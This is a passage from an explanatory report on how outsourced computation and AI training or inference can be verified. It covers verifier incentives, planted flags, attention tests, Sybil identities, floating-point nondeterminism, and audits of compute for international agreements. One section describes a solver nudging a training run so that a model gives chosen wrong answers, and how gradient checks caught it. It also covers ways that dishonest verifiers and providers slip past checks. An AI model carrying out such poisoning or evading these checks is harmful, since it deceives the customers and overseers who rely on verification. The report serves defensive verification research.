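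The full table also covers reports of actual cheating, and the incentives hold as long as fewer than 4.5% of computations are dishonest. The scheme needs no referee because the payments never depend on what was really in the computation. But verifiers earn more by being honest only if the other verifiers are mostly honest. Zhao and colleagues give a general formula for how many rogue verifiers a payment table can tolerate. For this table, the formula guarantees safety only if rogues make up less than about 1.4% of the other verifiers, so it would take about 75 verifiers for the guarantee to cover even one rogue.

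Verifiers who trust each other can also have one member do the check while the others copy its report. Zhao and colleagues show that scoring verifiers in pairs can't make this clearly unprofitable for a small group in a large network. They consider the damage limited because at least one member has done the check. However, the customer has paid for several checks.

### Who could afford to do the work twice?

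Duplicating every task doubles the bill. Dong and colleagues estimated that companies saved 50% to 69% by moving from their own machines to Amazon's cloud. At those savings, hiring two clouds would cost 62% to 100% as much as doing the work in-house, and three would cost 93% to 150%, so Dong and colleagues insisted on only two.

Paying even two re-executors to repeat an entire large AI training run is out of the question, so several could share only a sample of it. Suppose a run cost $100 million and has 1,000 segments, of which an auditor wants 30 repeated. Giving each of the 30 to two re-executors would cost $6 million. If each re-executor puts down a $1 million deposit and can't tell which segments are duplicated, then by Khouzani and colleagues' formula the auditor needs to duplicate only one or two of the 30, and the total falls to about $3.1 million.

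The auditor might not need even those, because the developer has already computed every segment once. The developer's committed checkpoint can serve as the second answer, provided the re-executor doesn't see it. The auditor gives the re-executor the starting checkpoint and the data, and asks for the resulting weights. If the re-executor makes them up, they won't match the developer's, and a dispute will show who is wrong. But if the auditor shows the re-executor both checkpoints and asks whether training from the first produces the second, the re-executor can say yes without doing any work, which brings back the verifier's dilemma.

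This arrangement requires a way to compare results that allows for small numerical differences between honest runs. It also fails if the developer gives its checkpoint to the re-executor, and a developer that has faked a segment has a strong incentive to do so. A few secret duplicates would help, because the developer would then have to contact every re-executor who might receive that segment.

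## Can verifiers be paid for finding marks that do no harm?

An auditor who hides a developer's checkpoint from a re-executor is testing the re-executor against a known answer. Golle and Mironov (2001) built a scheme on known answers, which they call ringers, in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*. In their scheme, a customer asks volunteers to search through a huge number of possibilities, such as the keys that might unlock an encrypted message. Before handing out the work, the customer picks a few possibilities at random from each volunteer's share and computes their results. The customer puts these results on a list with the one it is looking for, and the volunteer has to name every possibility that leads to a result on the list.

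A volunteer that searches only a fraction *p* of its share finds all *n* ringers with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten ringers, a volunteer that stops halfway finds them all about once in 1,000 attempts, and one that stops after 90% of the work finds them all 35% of the time. If it knows there are ten, it could also stop after the tenth match, on average 91% of the way through. The customer can prevent this by adding bogus ringers, which match nothing, so that the volunteer never knows whether it has found everything.

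Ringers involve no false results, so nobody has to correct anything afterwards. But they suit work that splits into many small, independent pieces, a few of which the customer can do itself. Each stage of a training run starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so the customer can't work out the result of stage 700 in advance without doing the first 699. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the solver place the marks while it trains.

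### Flags in a training run

Zhao and colleagues' theorem about pass-or-fail reports left open two remedies, planting wrong work and asking verifiers for more informative reports. They first considered planting complete false training runs. A mostly genuine run would cost nearly as much to produce as a full one, while a verifier would discover a mostly false run at the first stage it checked and could skip the others. Planting a single wrong stage inside a real run would be cheaper, but every later stage would build on it, and the customer could end up with a damaged model.

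Their solution is a harmless deviation, which they call a flag. During training, a model sees its examples in a random order, which the software generates from a starting number called a seed. Another seed gives a different order and slightly different weights, but the training is just as good. In this protocol, each stage has an ordinary seed and two permitted alternatives, A and B. All three depend on the latest block of the blockchain and on the solver's identity, so a solver can't submit a run that it prepared earlier or copied from somebody else. The protocol then works as follows:

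1. The solver divides the run into *T* stages and secretly chooses a share η of them to flag, half with A and half with B. It commits to the list by publishing a hash.
2. It trains the model, using the seeds on its list, and publishes a hash of the weights after each stage.
3. Five verifiers each contribute a random number. Together, these numbers determine which stages all five will check, and the solver hands over the weights before and after each one.
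4. Each verifier re-runs the stage with the ordinary seed. If the result doesn't match, it tries A or B, chosen at random. It reports that flag if the result matches and the other flag if it doesn't.
5. The verifiers commit to their reports before anyone reveals one. The solver then reveals its list.
6. For each stage, the answer that at least three verifiers gave counts as correct. If the solver's list says something else, the solver fails.

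A verifier receives a reward *R*₁ for each flag on which it agrees with the majority, and nothing for an ordinary stage. It pays a fine of 2*R*₁ for each stage on which it disagrees.

The verifiers see the weights at both ends of the stage, which would let a lazy re-executor simply confirm that one leads to the other. Here a verifier also has to name the seed, and it can find that out only by re-running the stage. (This assumes that it gets exactly the same numbers as the solver from the same steps.)

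The scheme uses two types of flag to give the verifier a reason to do a second re-run when the ordinary seed fails. If there were only one type, the verifier could skip the second re-run and report a flag immediately, and a solver could pass off any made-up stage as a flagged one. With two types, a verifier who guesses is wrong half the time and then pays a fine twice as large as the reward.

A made-up stage matches neither seed, so each verifier ends up reporting A or B at random. The majority then contradicts the solver's list half the time. Plain re-execution would expose every made-up stage the verifiers check, so flags make each check less effective. Suppose the solver makes up 100 of 1,000 stages and the verifiers check 20. The solver escapes detection 12% of the time under plain re-execution and 36% of the time with flags. With flags, the verifiers would have to check 41 stages to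 get back to 12%.

### What a flag has to pay

If a training run costs *M*, re-running one stage costs *M*/*T*. A diligent verifier re-runs an ordinary stage once and a flagged stage twice, so it spends (1 + η)*M*/*T* per stage on average and earns η*R*₁. It breaks even when *R*₁ is (*M*/*T*)(1/η + 1). Zhao and colleagues ask for almost twice as much,

*R*₁ > (*M*/*T*)(2/η + 1),

because verifiers need a margin in case some solvers are dishonest.

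Take a $10 million training run with 1,000 stages, of which 10% are flagged. Re-running a stage costs $10,000, so each flag must pay more than $210,000. A verifier who checks 20 stages finds two flags on average and receives about $420,000, after spending about $220,000 on re-runs. For each stage, its choices work out as follows:

| What the verifier does | Average gain or loss per stage |
|---|---|
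| Re-runs the stage as the protocol requires | +$10,000 |
| Reports "ordinary" without looking | −$42,000 |
| Reports flag A without looking | −$388,500 |

All five verifiers together receive $2.1 million, or 21% of the cost of the training run, for checking 2% of its stages.

Flagging more stages hardly changes the bill, but it makes a verifier's income much steadier. With 40% flagged, the reward per flag has to be only $60,000, and a verifier receives about $480,000 for re-runs that cost it $280,000. With 10% flagged, a verifier finds no flags in 20 stages about 12% of the time and loses the $200,000 it spent. With 40% flagged, this almost never happens. Even with 10% flagged, a verifier's income is far steadier than under TrueBit's jackpots.

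Flags also deter verifiers from skipping some of their assigned stages, which could save them money in the design without flags. With flags, the protocol settles each stage separately. In the example above, skipping any stage, including the last, leaves a verifier $52,000 worse off on average than checking it, even if no solver ever cheats.

Zhao and colleagues tested the protocol by training two small image-recognition models on a computer with one graphics card. Each run had 1,000 stages, 20% of them flagged, and five verifiers checked it. An honest solver received twice its computing cost, and one that failed received nothing but paid no fine. Dishonest solvers submitted models trained earlier, models copied from others, random weights, and runs with altered training settings. These attacks always failed because they made every stage wrong. The only cheating solvers that sometimes succeeded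 were those that trained some stages honestly and made up the rest. When each verifier checked at least ten stages, such a solver lost money unless it trained at least 90% of the run's stages honestly.

In a timing test, training took 2,782 seconds, and a verifier took 171 seconds, or 6.1% of the training time, to check 50 stages of an honest run. That fits the formula above, which gives 60 re-runs, or 6.0%. (One of the paper's lemmas gives 1 + η/2 re-runs per stage, which would make it 5.5%, but the terms in its proof add up to 1 + η.) Five verifiers would together use about 31% of the training time. Each would also have to download 14% to 18% as much data as the whole training run generated, because it needs full copies of the weights.

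These experiments measured what dishonest solvers could do without being caught and how long the checks took. No verifier in them could choose to skip work to increase its profit. The argument that flags keep verifiers diligent therefore rests on the payment calculations, which depend on the vote.

### Trusting the majority

The payments keep verifiers honest only if at most two of the five are dishonest, because three who conspire can decide what counts as correct. In the example, they could report flag A on all 20 stages without re-running any, and each would collect $4.2 million. The two honest verifiers would pay fines, and the honest solver would fail. Zhao and colleagues mention that a solver might dispute a result and that later users might check it, but their voting procedure includes no appeal.

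A smaller conspiracy with the solver weakens the check without defeating it. If one verifier works for the solver, the chance that a made-up stage fails drops from 1/2 to 5/16, and with two it drops to 1/8. To compensate, the verifiers have to check 60% more stages in the first case and 300% more in the second. The solver also placed all the flags, so it could give a list of their locations to a verifier who wants to skip the work.

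Honest verifiers can lose money when a stage really is false. Their reports on it are random, so each has a 5-in-16 chance of being in the minority and paying the $420,000 fine. On average, the vote earns an honest verifier about $13,000 on such a stage, which doesn't cover the $20,000 it spent on two re-runs. The scheme therefore works only if false stages are rare. By the paper's formula, its guarantee holds in this example when fewer than about 1.7% of solvers are dishonest. Rewards for catching errors have the opposite weakness to flags, because verifiers stop looking when errors are too rare.

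### Attention tests

Flags require the solver to change how it does the computation, but attention tests do not. In an attention test, a verifier must provide, at an unpredictable moment, something that only a party that did the work would know. Offchain Labs suggested such tests for Arbitrum in 2019. Lee (2025) worked out a detailed version for optimistic rollups, the Randomized Attention Test, in *Looking for Attention*.

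A rollup's solver regularly posts a Merkle root that summarises every account on the rollup. In Lee's design, a program on the main blockchain sometimes responds by picking one verifier at random. The verifier must then submit, within a time limit, the two hashes directly below the root in the tree, which it can work out if it has processed all the transactions itself. The program hashes the pair together, and the verifier passes if the result matches the root. If the result doesn't match, a dispute begins over who is wrong. A verifier that doesn't answer in time pays a fine. Without the time limit, a verifier could skip the work and catch up only when the program picked it.

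Let *c* be the cost of staying attentive during the period between two claims, *N* the number of verifiers, *F* the fine, and *q* the chance that a claim triggers a test. Each verifier then faces a test with probability *q*/*N*, and attention is worthwhile if

*c* ≤ *qF* / *N*.

Lee assumes that a verifier costs $600 a month to run and that the solver posts a claim every ten minutes, which makes *c* about 14 cents. With ten verifiers and a fine of $498, testing one verifier after 0.28% of claims, about once every two and a half days, is enough. Each verifier is then tested about every 25 days, and an idle one would save $498 in that time. (The paper prints 75 days, which would follow from a monthly cost of $200.) With 100 verifiers, tests would have to be ten times as frequent, because each test still reaches only one verifier.

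A dishonest solver might be able to influence the random draw so that no test falls on a false claim. Lee shows that this doesn't affect verifiers' incentive to check, because the tests on true claims keep them attentive, including when a false claim arrives.

*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) uses rewards as well as fines and has every verifier take part each time. A verifier re-runs a batch of transactions and builds a Merkle tree of the intermediate steps. It keeps the tree's root unpublished and combines it with its own secret key to produce a random-looking number and a proof that lets others check that number. If the number is low enough, the verifier publishes it and wins a bounty. The other verifiers can check it against their own root. One who finds a mistake can challenge it and take a reward, and whoever loses the challenge forfeits its deposit.

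In the paper's example, ten verifiers with equal deposits each win about one batch in five, so the bounty has to be at least five times the cost of a check. Sheng and colleagues estimate that cost at $0.006 per batch of 200 transactions, which makes the minimum bounty $0.03. Settling a dispute costs about $600, which the deposits have to cover.

The scheme's weak point is that all ten verifiers could agree to use the same made-up root. Nobody would be left to notice, so they could all collect bounties without doing any work. They could even enforce the agreement with a contract that punishes anyone who submits the true root. Sheng and colleagues propose rewarding the first verifier who secretly reveals the fraud. In their example, the reward must be about $720 to cover the deposit and bounty that the informer loses. The informer must also stay anonymous, or the contract could punish it. Sheng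 and colleagues doubt that the similar scheme by Dong and colleagues would protect informers, because the payouts could reveal who they are.

The system was tested on a trial version of Ethereum, where ten operators on three continents watched two rollups. The checks added very little computation to a rollup node's normal work. However, to avoid re-running each whole period, the software recorded the intermediate steps of only one block per period, so a proof covered only that block. Bounties were also counted but not paid. The trial showed that verifiers can produce these proofs with little extra computation, but it didn't test whether payment makes them diligent.

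### When pay buys accounts instead of checkers

A reward for informing can break up an agreement between ten companies, but not between ten accounts owned by one company. Anchuri and colleagues worked out when a company would want to claim under several names.

Suppose *A* operators each pay *c* to run a node and *d* to register one identity, and they share a reward *G* equally. For all of them to cover their costs, *G* must be at least *A*(*c* + *d*). If one operator registers a second identity, it holds two of *A* + 1 shares and pays *d* again, but it doesn't need a second node. The extra identity is not worthwhile if

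2*G* / (*A* + 1) − 2*d* ≤ *G* / *A* − *d*,

which means that *G* can be at most *dA*(*A* + 1) / (*A* − 1). Both conditions can hold only if

*A* ≤ 1 + 2*d*/*c*.

Anchuri and colleagues prove that this limit applies whenever the total reward doesn't fall as more identities join. Increasing the reward can't remove the limit, because if nodes are expensive and identities are cheap, an operator who already has a node can claim the extra money more cheaply than a newcomer can.

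In *Proof of Diligence*, a second identity takes almost no computing work, since the operator only combines the same root with another key. An identity's main cost is the interest lost on its deposit, which Anchuri and colleagues put at 1.4 cents an hour for one ETH, compared with a dollar an hour for an Arbitrum node. If this interest were the only cost, the formula would support just one independent operator. They also point out that a verifier needs only the root to claim a bounty, so it could get the root from someone else.

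TRACE, a newer attention test by one of the same researchers, requires separate work for each identity. For every block, an identity has to produce a cryptographic proof that it knows the whole list of intermediate values from the computation. Its key affects nearly every step of the proof, so an operator has to redo most of the work for each identity. The designer can increase this work by lengthening the list. An operator could still get the list from another operator, but that would mean transferring a lot of data.

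For Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum rollup, the costs are high because there is a new block every quarter of a second. At the standard length, a proof takes 0.72 seconds on a fast desktop processor, so one identity keeps about three such machines busy all the time. Anchuri and colleagues calculate how many independent operators each length would support:

| Machines per identity | Cost per identity, per hour | Independent operators |
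|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $0.26 | 1 |
| 2.9 (standard length) | $0.91 | 2 |
| 11.6 | $3.61 | 8 |
| 46 | $14.27 | 29 |

With 29 operators, the proofs would cost about $300,000 a month. The only purpose of this extra computing is to make additional identities expensive.

A cheaper option is a reward that falls once there are more identities than the rollup wants. In the paper's example, each of *x* identities receives 63 − 2*x* dollars an hour. Thirty operators with one identity each receive $3 apiece and keep $1.09 after costs. If one of them adds a second identity, the payment per identity drops to $1 and that operator loses money. With 30 identities, the rollup pays $90 an hour in total, whereas 29 operators with the most expensive proofs would need at least $443.

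But the same formula also allows an equilibrium in which 15 operators have two identities each. The rollup would record 30 identities in both cases and couldn't detect that it was getting half as many checks. An attacker could also add two identities at a small loss, which would reduce the reward to zero for everyone and might drive the others out. TrueBit's shrinking jackpot has a similar weakness.

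The limit is much harder to meet when the shared work is expensive. Suppose a network of strangers divided a fixed reward among everyone who did the $220,000 check from the training example. To get five independent checks, it would have to make each identity cost at least $440,000, twice the cost of the check. Zhao and colleagues let verifiers join freely until all five places are full, so one operator could take three places, do at most one check and control the vote.

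### Would an attentive verifier report an error?

A correct answer to an attention test shows that somebody did the computation, but not that the verifier compared its result with the solver's claim or would object if the two differed. In their trial, Sheng and colleagues used software that could prove a verifier had done the work, but they had not yet built the part that manages alerts. A verifier running it could have earned every bounty while a false claim went through.

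Lee's test has another gap. The blockchain compares the verifier's two hashes with the solver's own root, so a solver who posts a false root may know which pair of hashes produces it and can give that pair to the verifier under test. Lee also warns that a verifier may follow every transaction correctly and still be unable to prove an error in a dispute, and cites a misconfigured virtual machine at the rollup Kroma in 2024.

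Still, a verifier that has done the work is much more likely to report an error than one that hasn't. It can compare its result with the claim with almost no extra work, so a reward for catching errors no longer has to pay for the check. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a verifier that has already spent $1 on the check because of attention tests would gain $1 million by reporting a false claim, however rare such claims are. Attention tests and rewards for catching errors therefore work better together than either alone.

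A planted fault tests whether a verifier reports errors as well as whether it checks for them, because the verifier has to object to the result to get paid. The first planted fault would have revealed the missing alert software. Flags partly do this too, since a diligent verifier's usual report is enough to contradict a dishonest solver. But neither method stops a solver from bribing verifiers to stay silent. If a solver could steal $1 billion from a rollup and verifiers would earn $1 million for reporting the theft, the solver could offer each of them several times that amount, and would fail only if one of them refused.

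## Can a wrong step in AI training or inference be recognised and proved?

Planted faults, flags and rewards for catching errors all work only if a verifier can tell a wrong result from a right one. On a blockchain this is easy, because every computer that processes the same transactions correctly arrives at the same balances. But two honest runs of the same AI training step can produce slightly different numbers, so a verifier whose result differs from the solver's has to decide whether the solver did something wrong or the two computers rounded differently.

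### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers in AI models with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point, and round after each addition. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in that order gives 1. But if the computer first adds −65,504 and 1, it gets −65,503, which the format can't represent, so it rounds the result to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

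AI models consist mostly of long sums, which a chip divides among many small units working at the same time. How it divides them depends on the chip's design, the software version, the number of chips sharing the job and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). In another of Badash and colleagues' examples, the exact answer to a short multiplication is 0.002. One NVIDIA chip gives 0.0020 and another gives 0.

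Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects a model's answers. They asked models the same questions on 12 set-ups that combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so the answers should have been identical. With a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation across the set-ups was 9 percentage points for one model's score on a set of maths competition problems and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. With 32-bit numbers, neither varied.

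Such large differences can start when two words are almost equally likely to come next. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while on another set-up "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two answers differ by one word, everything after it can differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers.

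The underlying numbers usually differ much less than the text. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports deviations of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic on several kinds of processor, and of a few thousandths in a 16-bit format. Software updates can have a larger effect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that a model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between two major versions of NVIDIA's software.

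Even the smallest of these differences breaks the verification game, because changing one bit of a file changes its hash completely. Two honest players with different chips would disagree almost from the first step. The game would lead the referee to a step that both had computed honestly, and the player whose chip rounds like the referee's would win.

### Making every bit match

One remedy is to make honest runs produce identical results. Gensyn, which develops a network for machine-learning work, does this with a library called RepOps, short for reproducible operators (single operations in a model, such as matrix multiplication). Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the chip compute different entries at the same time but always adds the terms of each entry in the same order.

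*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses RepOps to adapt the verification game to AI. Two solvers who disagree first compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the training step where they diverged, then compare hashes within that step to find the first operator with a different result. The referee recomputes only that operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

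To find the disputed step, the solvers have to repeat part of the training with more frequent checkpoints. If they saved 20 checkpoints in each round, they repeat less than 6% of the run. If they saved 100, they repeat about 1%, but the checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters then take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

The fixed order slows the chip down. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary software on models from Meta's Llama family:

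| Task | Chip | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 58% |
| Training, 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Training, 1 billion parameters | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Inference, 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 98% |
| Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

This overhead is still small next to that of a cryptographic proof, which they estimate takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. But both sides of their comparison used 32-bit numbers. Developers usually train large models with fewer bits because it is faster, so switching to RepOps would slow them down more than the table suggests. RepOps also guarantees matching results only when each run uses a single chip, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

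Later work has reduced the loss of speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one method that fixes the order slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a widely used inference system. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its software for pretraining, later training and inference fully repeatable with minimal loss of speed. It did this to make its own runs easier to debug.

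A run that DeepSeek can repeat on its own chips might still give different numbers on an auditor's chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports software that gives identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips for the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. The software is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous best solution.

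The developer may not have to change its software if the verifier can reproduce how the developer's chips round numbers. Badash and colleagues used specially chosen inputs to work out how NVIDIA's matrix units add and round, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. The program matched the matrix units' results bit for bit when multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The verifier only needs to know which type of chip did the original work.

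Cankaya did this for the other parts of a language model as well. Repeated runs with the same type of chip, software, model and batch size were already identical, except in operations where several units add to the same total in whatever order they finish. These operations are rare in modern inference software. A provider therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it split the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Cankaya's program then predicted all 71 million intermediate values in one part of a model exactly.

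Imitating a chip in software is slow, but an auditor needs to re-run only a random sample of requests. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its requests, an auditor who re-runs 3,200 requests chosen at random has a 96% chance of catching it. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could re-run this sample in a day, however many requests the provider handles.

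This method covers only inference. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference software does, although frontier developers already prefer repeatable alternatives.

### Accepting small differences

The other remedy is to accept any result that is close enough. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this for inference. The model's owner first runs sample inputs on several types of chip, measures how much each operator's results differ, and sets thresholds at three times the largest differences. A challenger whose result falls outside the thresholds can start a dispute, which narrows the computation to the first operator where the two sides differ by more than the threshold.

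The referee first checks the solver's result for the disputed operator against a mathematical limit on how much rounding could ever change it. This limit is loose, so a result within it could still be wrong. In that case, a committee re-runs the operator and votes using the measured thresholds, which are 100 to 1,000 times tighter.

Yao and colleagues tested the mathematical limit and the measured thresholds with attacks that altered a model's intermediate values to change its prediction. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded while staying within the mathematical limit, and none succeeded within the measured thresholds. The system raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The method added 0.3% to the solver's running time, but a challenger still has to run the whole model.

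Training is harder to check this way because small differences can build up over thousands of steps. Researchers have shown that dishonest trainers can spoof early proof-of-learning checks, which re-ran parts of a training run and compared the resulting weights with the saved ones. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, compare gradients instead. A gradient gives the direction and size of the next adjustment to each weight, and it can reveal deviations that are hard to see in the weights themselves. Their protocol works as follows:

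1. Before the job starts, someone runs a short stretch of honest training on several types of chip and measures how far the gradients differ. Three times these differences becomes the boundary.
2. The solver trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and commits to the saved states.
3. A random draw picks some of the intervals. Each member of a committee starts from the saved state at the beginning of an interval and repeats the training to the end.
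4. The member computes one gradient from its own final weights and another from the solver's, using the same data for both.
5. The interval fails if the differences between the two gradients exceed the boundary. The boundary limits both typical and extreme differences, so an attacker can't hide a large change in a few places.

If a majority of the committee rejects any interval, the solver loses its pay and part of its deposit.

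Su and colleagues tried four ways of cheating on language and image models: skipping a tenth of each batch of data, reusing an old gradient, computing with fewer bits, and slightly altering the data. The check caught every altered interval it examined. The gradients typically differed by at least 700 times the boundary, and in some tests by more than a million times.

They also tried a subtler attack, in which the solver nudges the training so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer. This worked for 86% of the targets on a 4-billion-parameter language model when there was no check, but it never worked when the solver had to stay within the boundary. Ordinary tests of the finished model would be a poor substitute for this check. In another experiment, the attack succeeded on all ten targets for each of two models, while the models' accuracy on standard tests changed by less than 0.1 percentage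 points.

For a run of a million steps with a saved state every 2,000 steps, a five-member committee that checked 5% of the intervals between saved states added 14.3% to the computation. Saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. These figures are for fine-tuning about 25 million parameters of the language model, so we can infer little from them about pretraining on thousands of chips.

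OVIG doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma, because it pays committee members for pass-or-fail reports. Su and colleagues assume that most members are honest.

### Which model wrote the answer?

Models normally choose each token partly at random, which adds another source of variation to inference checks. Karvonen and colleagues remove it by having the provider and the verifier use the same seed for their random numbers. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the declared model and works out which token the model would have chosen at each point. This is faster than generating the answer, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

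When the provider is honest, its tokens match the verifier's more than 98% of the time, and the mismatches are usually near ties. The verifier scores each mismatch by how much higher the declared model rated its own choice than the provider's, then averages the scores. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the 16-bit original almost perfectly. When only the model's working memory was compressed, to 8 bits, detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

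If the provider also sends a short numerical summary of the model's internal values, the verifier can detect 4-bit compression from as few as two tokens. But the summary doesn't prove that the declared model wrote the text, because a provider could produce the text some other way and then run it through that model to get a valid summary. This would save the provider little, since it would still have to run the declared model.

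These methods require the model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on a model's output are often easy to evade. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that detection depends heavily on the prompt. With a suitable prompt, the test flagged 42% of a compressed model's answers, so about 72 queries would usually expose a provider that used the compressed model for a tenth of requests. With a less suitable prompt, the test flagged only 6%, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%.

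A provider can also prove its work without revealing the model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic checks on a small share of requests to detect substituted models, compressed models and overcharging. The checks reduced the capacity of the provider's system by less than 1% because most requests need no proof.

### What tolerance lets through, and whom it accuses

A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest set-up also lets some dishonest results pass. Karvonen and colleagues found this with a 30-billion-parameter model. When the provider and the verifier used the same chips and software, the researchers could use their standard score to reliably detect a provider that had made the model's choices slightly more random than declared. When they accepted results from two types of chip, they could no longer do so reliably.

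But a tight tolerance leads to false accusations. When Su and colleagues measured a boundary on one dataset and used it to check honest training on another, it rejected 1.1% of the intervals. If every interval carried that risk, an audit of 25 intervals would accuse an honest solver 24% of the time. In most of their other tests, the rejection rate was far lower, and often zero.

False accusations also make penalties less effective, because honest solvers sometimes pay them too. Let *p* be the chance of catching a cheat and η the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work. If a cheat gains nothing except the cost it saves, Su and colleagues' condition for honesty to pay better becomes

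(*p* − η) × (pay + penalty) > cost saved by cheating.

Suppose cheating saves $10,000 and the audit catches it 5% of the time. If honest work always passes, the lost pay and the penalty together must exceed $200,000 to deter cheating. If the audit wrongly rejects 1% of honest solvers, they must exceed $250,000. If it rejects 5%, no penalty is large enough.

False alarms are a particular problem for planted faults because planted faults are rare. If one interval in 1,000 contained a planted fault and the check wrongly rejected 1.1% of the others, verifiers would raise about 11 false alarms for each planted fault they found. Under TrueBit's rules, they would lose a deposit for each false alarm. They could avoid this by reporting only very large differences, but then they would miss small real faults. Flags, similarly, work only if a different training seed changes the result by more than the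 tolerance.

When a check fails, someone has to find out why. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checking agreements between rival states, notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. If the parties treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they excuse mismatches too easily, a cheat can blame a malfunction. The draft therefore calls for a pre-agreed procedure that reveals more and more information until the cause is clear.

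Exact methods leave less room for such excuses, but they depend on accurate records. An honest provider that recorded the wrong software version could fail every check.

### What would it cost to re-run part of a large training run?

For the $100 million training run in the earlier example, re-running 30 of the 1,000 segments once costs about $3 million, or $15 million if five verifiers each do it. The draft design suggests that developers and governments will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. By that standard, re-running the 30 segments once might be acceptable, but re-running them five times probably wouldn't be.

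Exact matching could cost much more than the re-runs themselves. The developer doesn't know which segments the auditor will pick, so it has to use reproducible software for the whole run. If the run took 67% longer as a result, as in Arun and colleagues' test with a small model, the added cost would be $67 million. A 20% loss of speed would add $25 million. Exact matching is affordable only if the slowdown is very small, as DeepSeek reports, or if the auditor can imitate the developer's rounding. A tolerance-based check avoids this expense because it lets the developer use its normal software.

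An auditor with 900 chips might also have to check training done on 30,000. Splitting a sum among fewer chips changes the order of the additions, so the auditor won't get identical numbers unless its software follows the original order. Arun and colleagues left reproducibility across several chips to future work.

### Which faults would re-execution catch?

Re-execution works best when the fault is in a specific piece of work that the developer has declared. The table starts with the faults it would catch most reliably:

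| Fault | Would re-execution catch it? | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong training step | Yes, if the auditor re-runs that segment | Errors within the tolerance or in segments the auditor doesn't pick |
| A substituted or compressed model | Yes, usually from a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, if the auditor has the weights and the seed | Substitution on a small share of requests, or slight changes in settings |
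| Undeclared training data | Yes, if the developer used it in a segment the auditor re-runs | Data the developer used before the first declared checkpoint |
| A misreported amount of computation | Only in part, because it confirms the cost of declared work | Runs that the developer left out |
| Computation on undeclared chips | No | All of it |

Undeclared data changes the weights, so training on the declared data won't reproduce the next checkpoint. However, a developer could train a model on secret data first and present the result as its untrained starting point. To rule this out, an auditor could require the developer to generate the starting weights from a public random number, so that anyone can recreate them.

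Re-running a segment also shows how many operations it takes, and multiplying by the number of segments gives a total for the declared run. If the developer reports 8 × 10²⁵ operations but the declared segments add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶, the auditor will notice. But if the developer leaves out the early segments and starts the declared run from a later checkpoint, the auditor will miss them unless it also checks where the starting weights came from.

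Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose looking for missing work by counting chip-hours, a version of the bookkeeping described earlier. A verifier first checks a data centre's register of jobs by re-running some of them. The data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 6.9 million, the other 300,000 could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations at the chip speed assumed earlier, which is less than half a percent of 10²⁶.

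This calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of how long each job should take. If the declared jobs needed 20% fewer chip-hours than the developer claimed, the developer could have used another 1.4 million chip-hours for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's best possible efficiency as a problem that needs more research.

Checks on declared records cannot reveal computation on undeclared chips, even if the arithmetic is exact and the verifier is diligent, because the verifier has no checkpoint to re-run and the chip-hours don't appear in the declared total. Scher and Thiergart propose physical inspections to count the chips in known data centres, and cameras to make sure none leave. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for hidden data centres.

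## What changes when the checker is an auditor and the checked party is an AI developer?

An auditor who re-runs part of a training run would work under a contract and sign a report, which removes some of the problems that blockchain designers had to solve. But the auditor would also lack tools those designers relied on, such as public data and a neutral referee.

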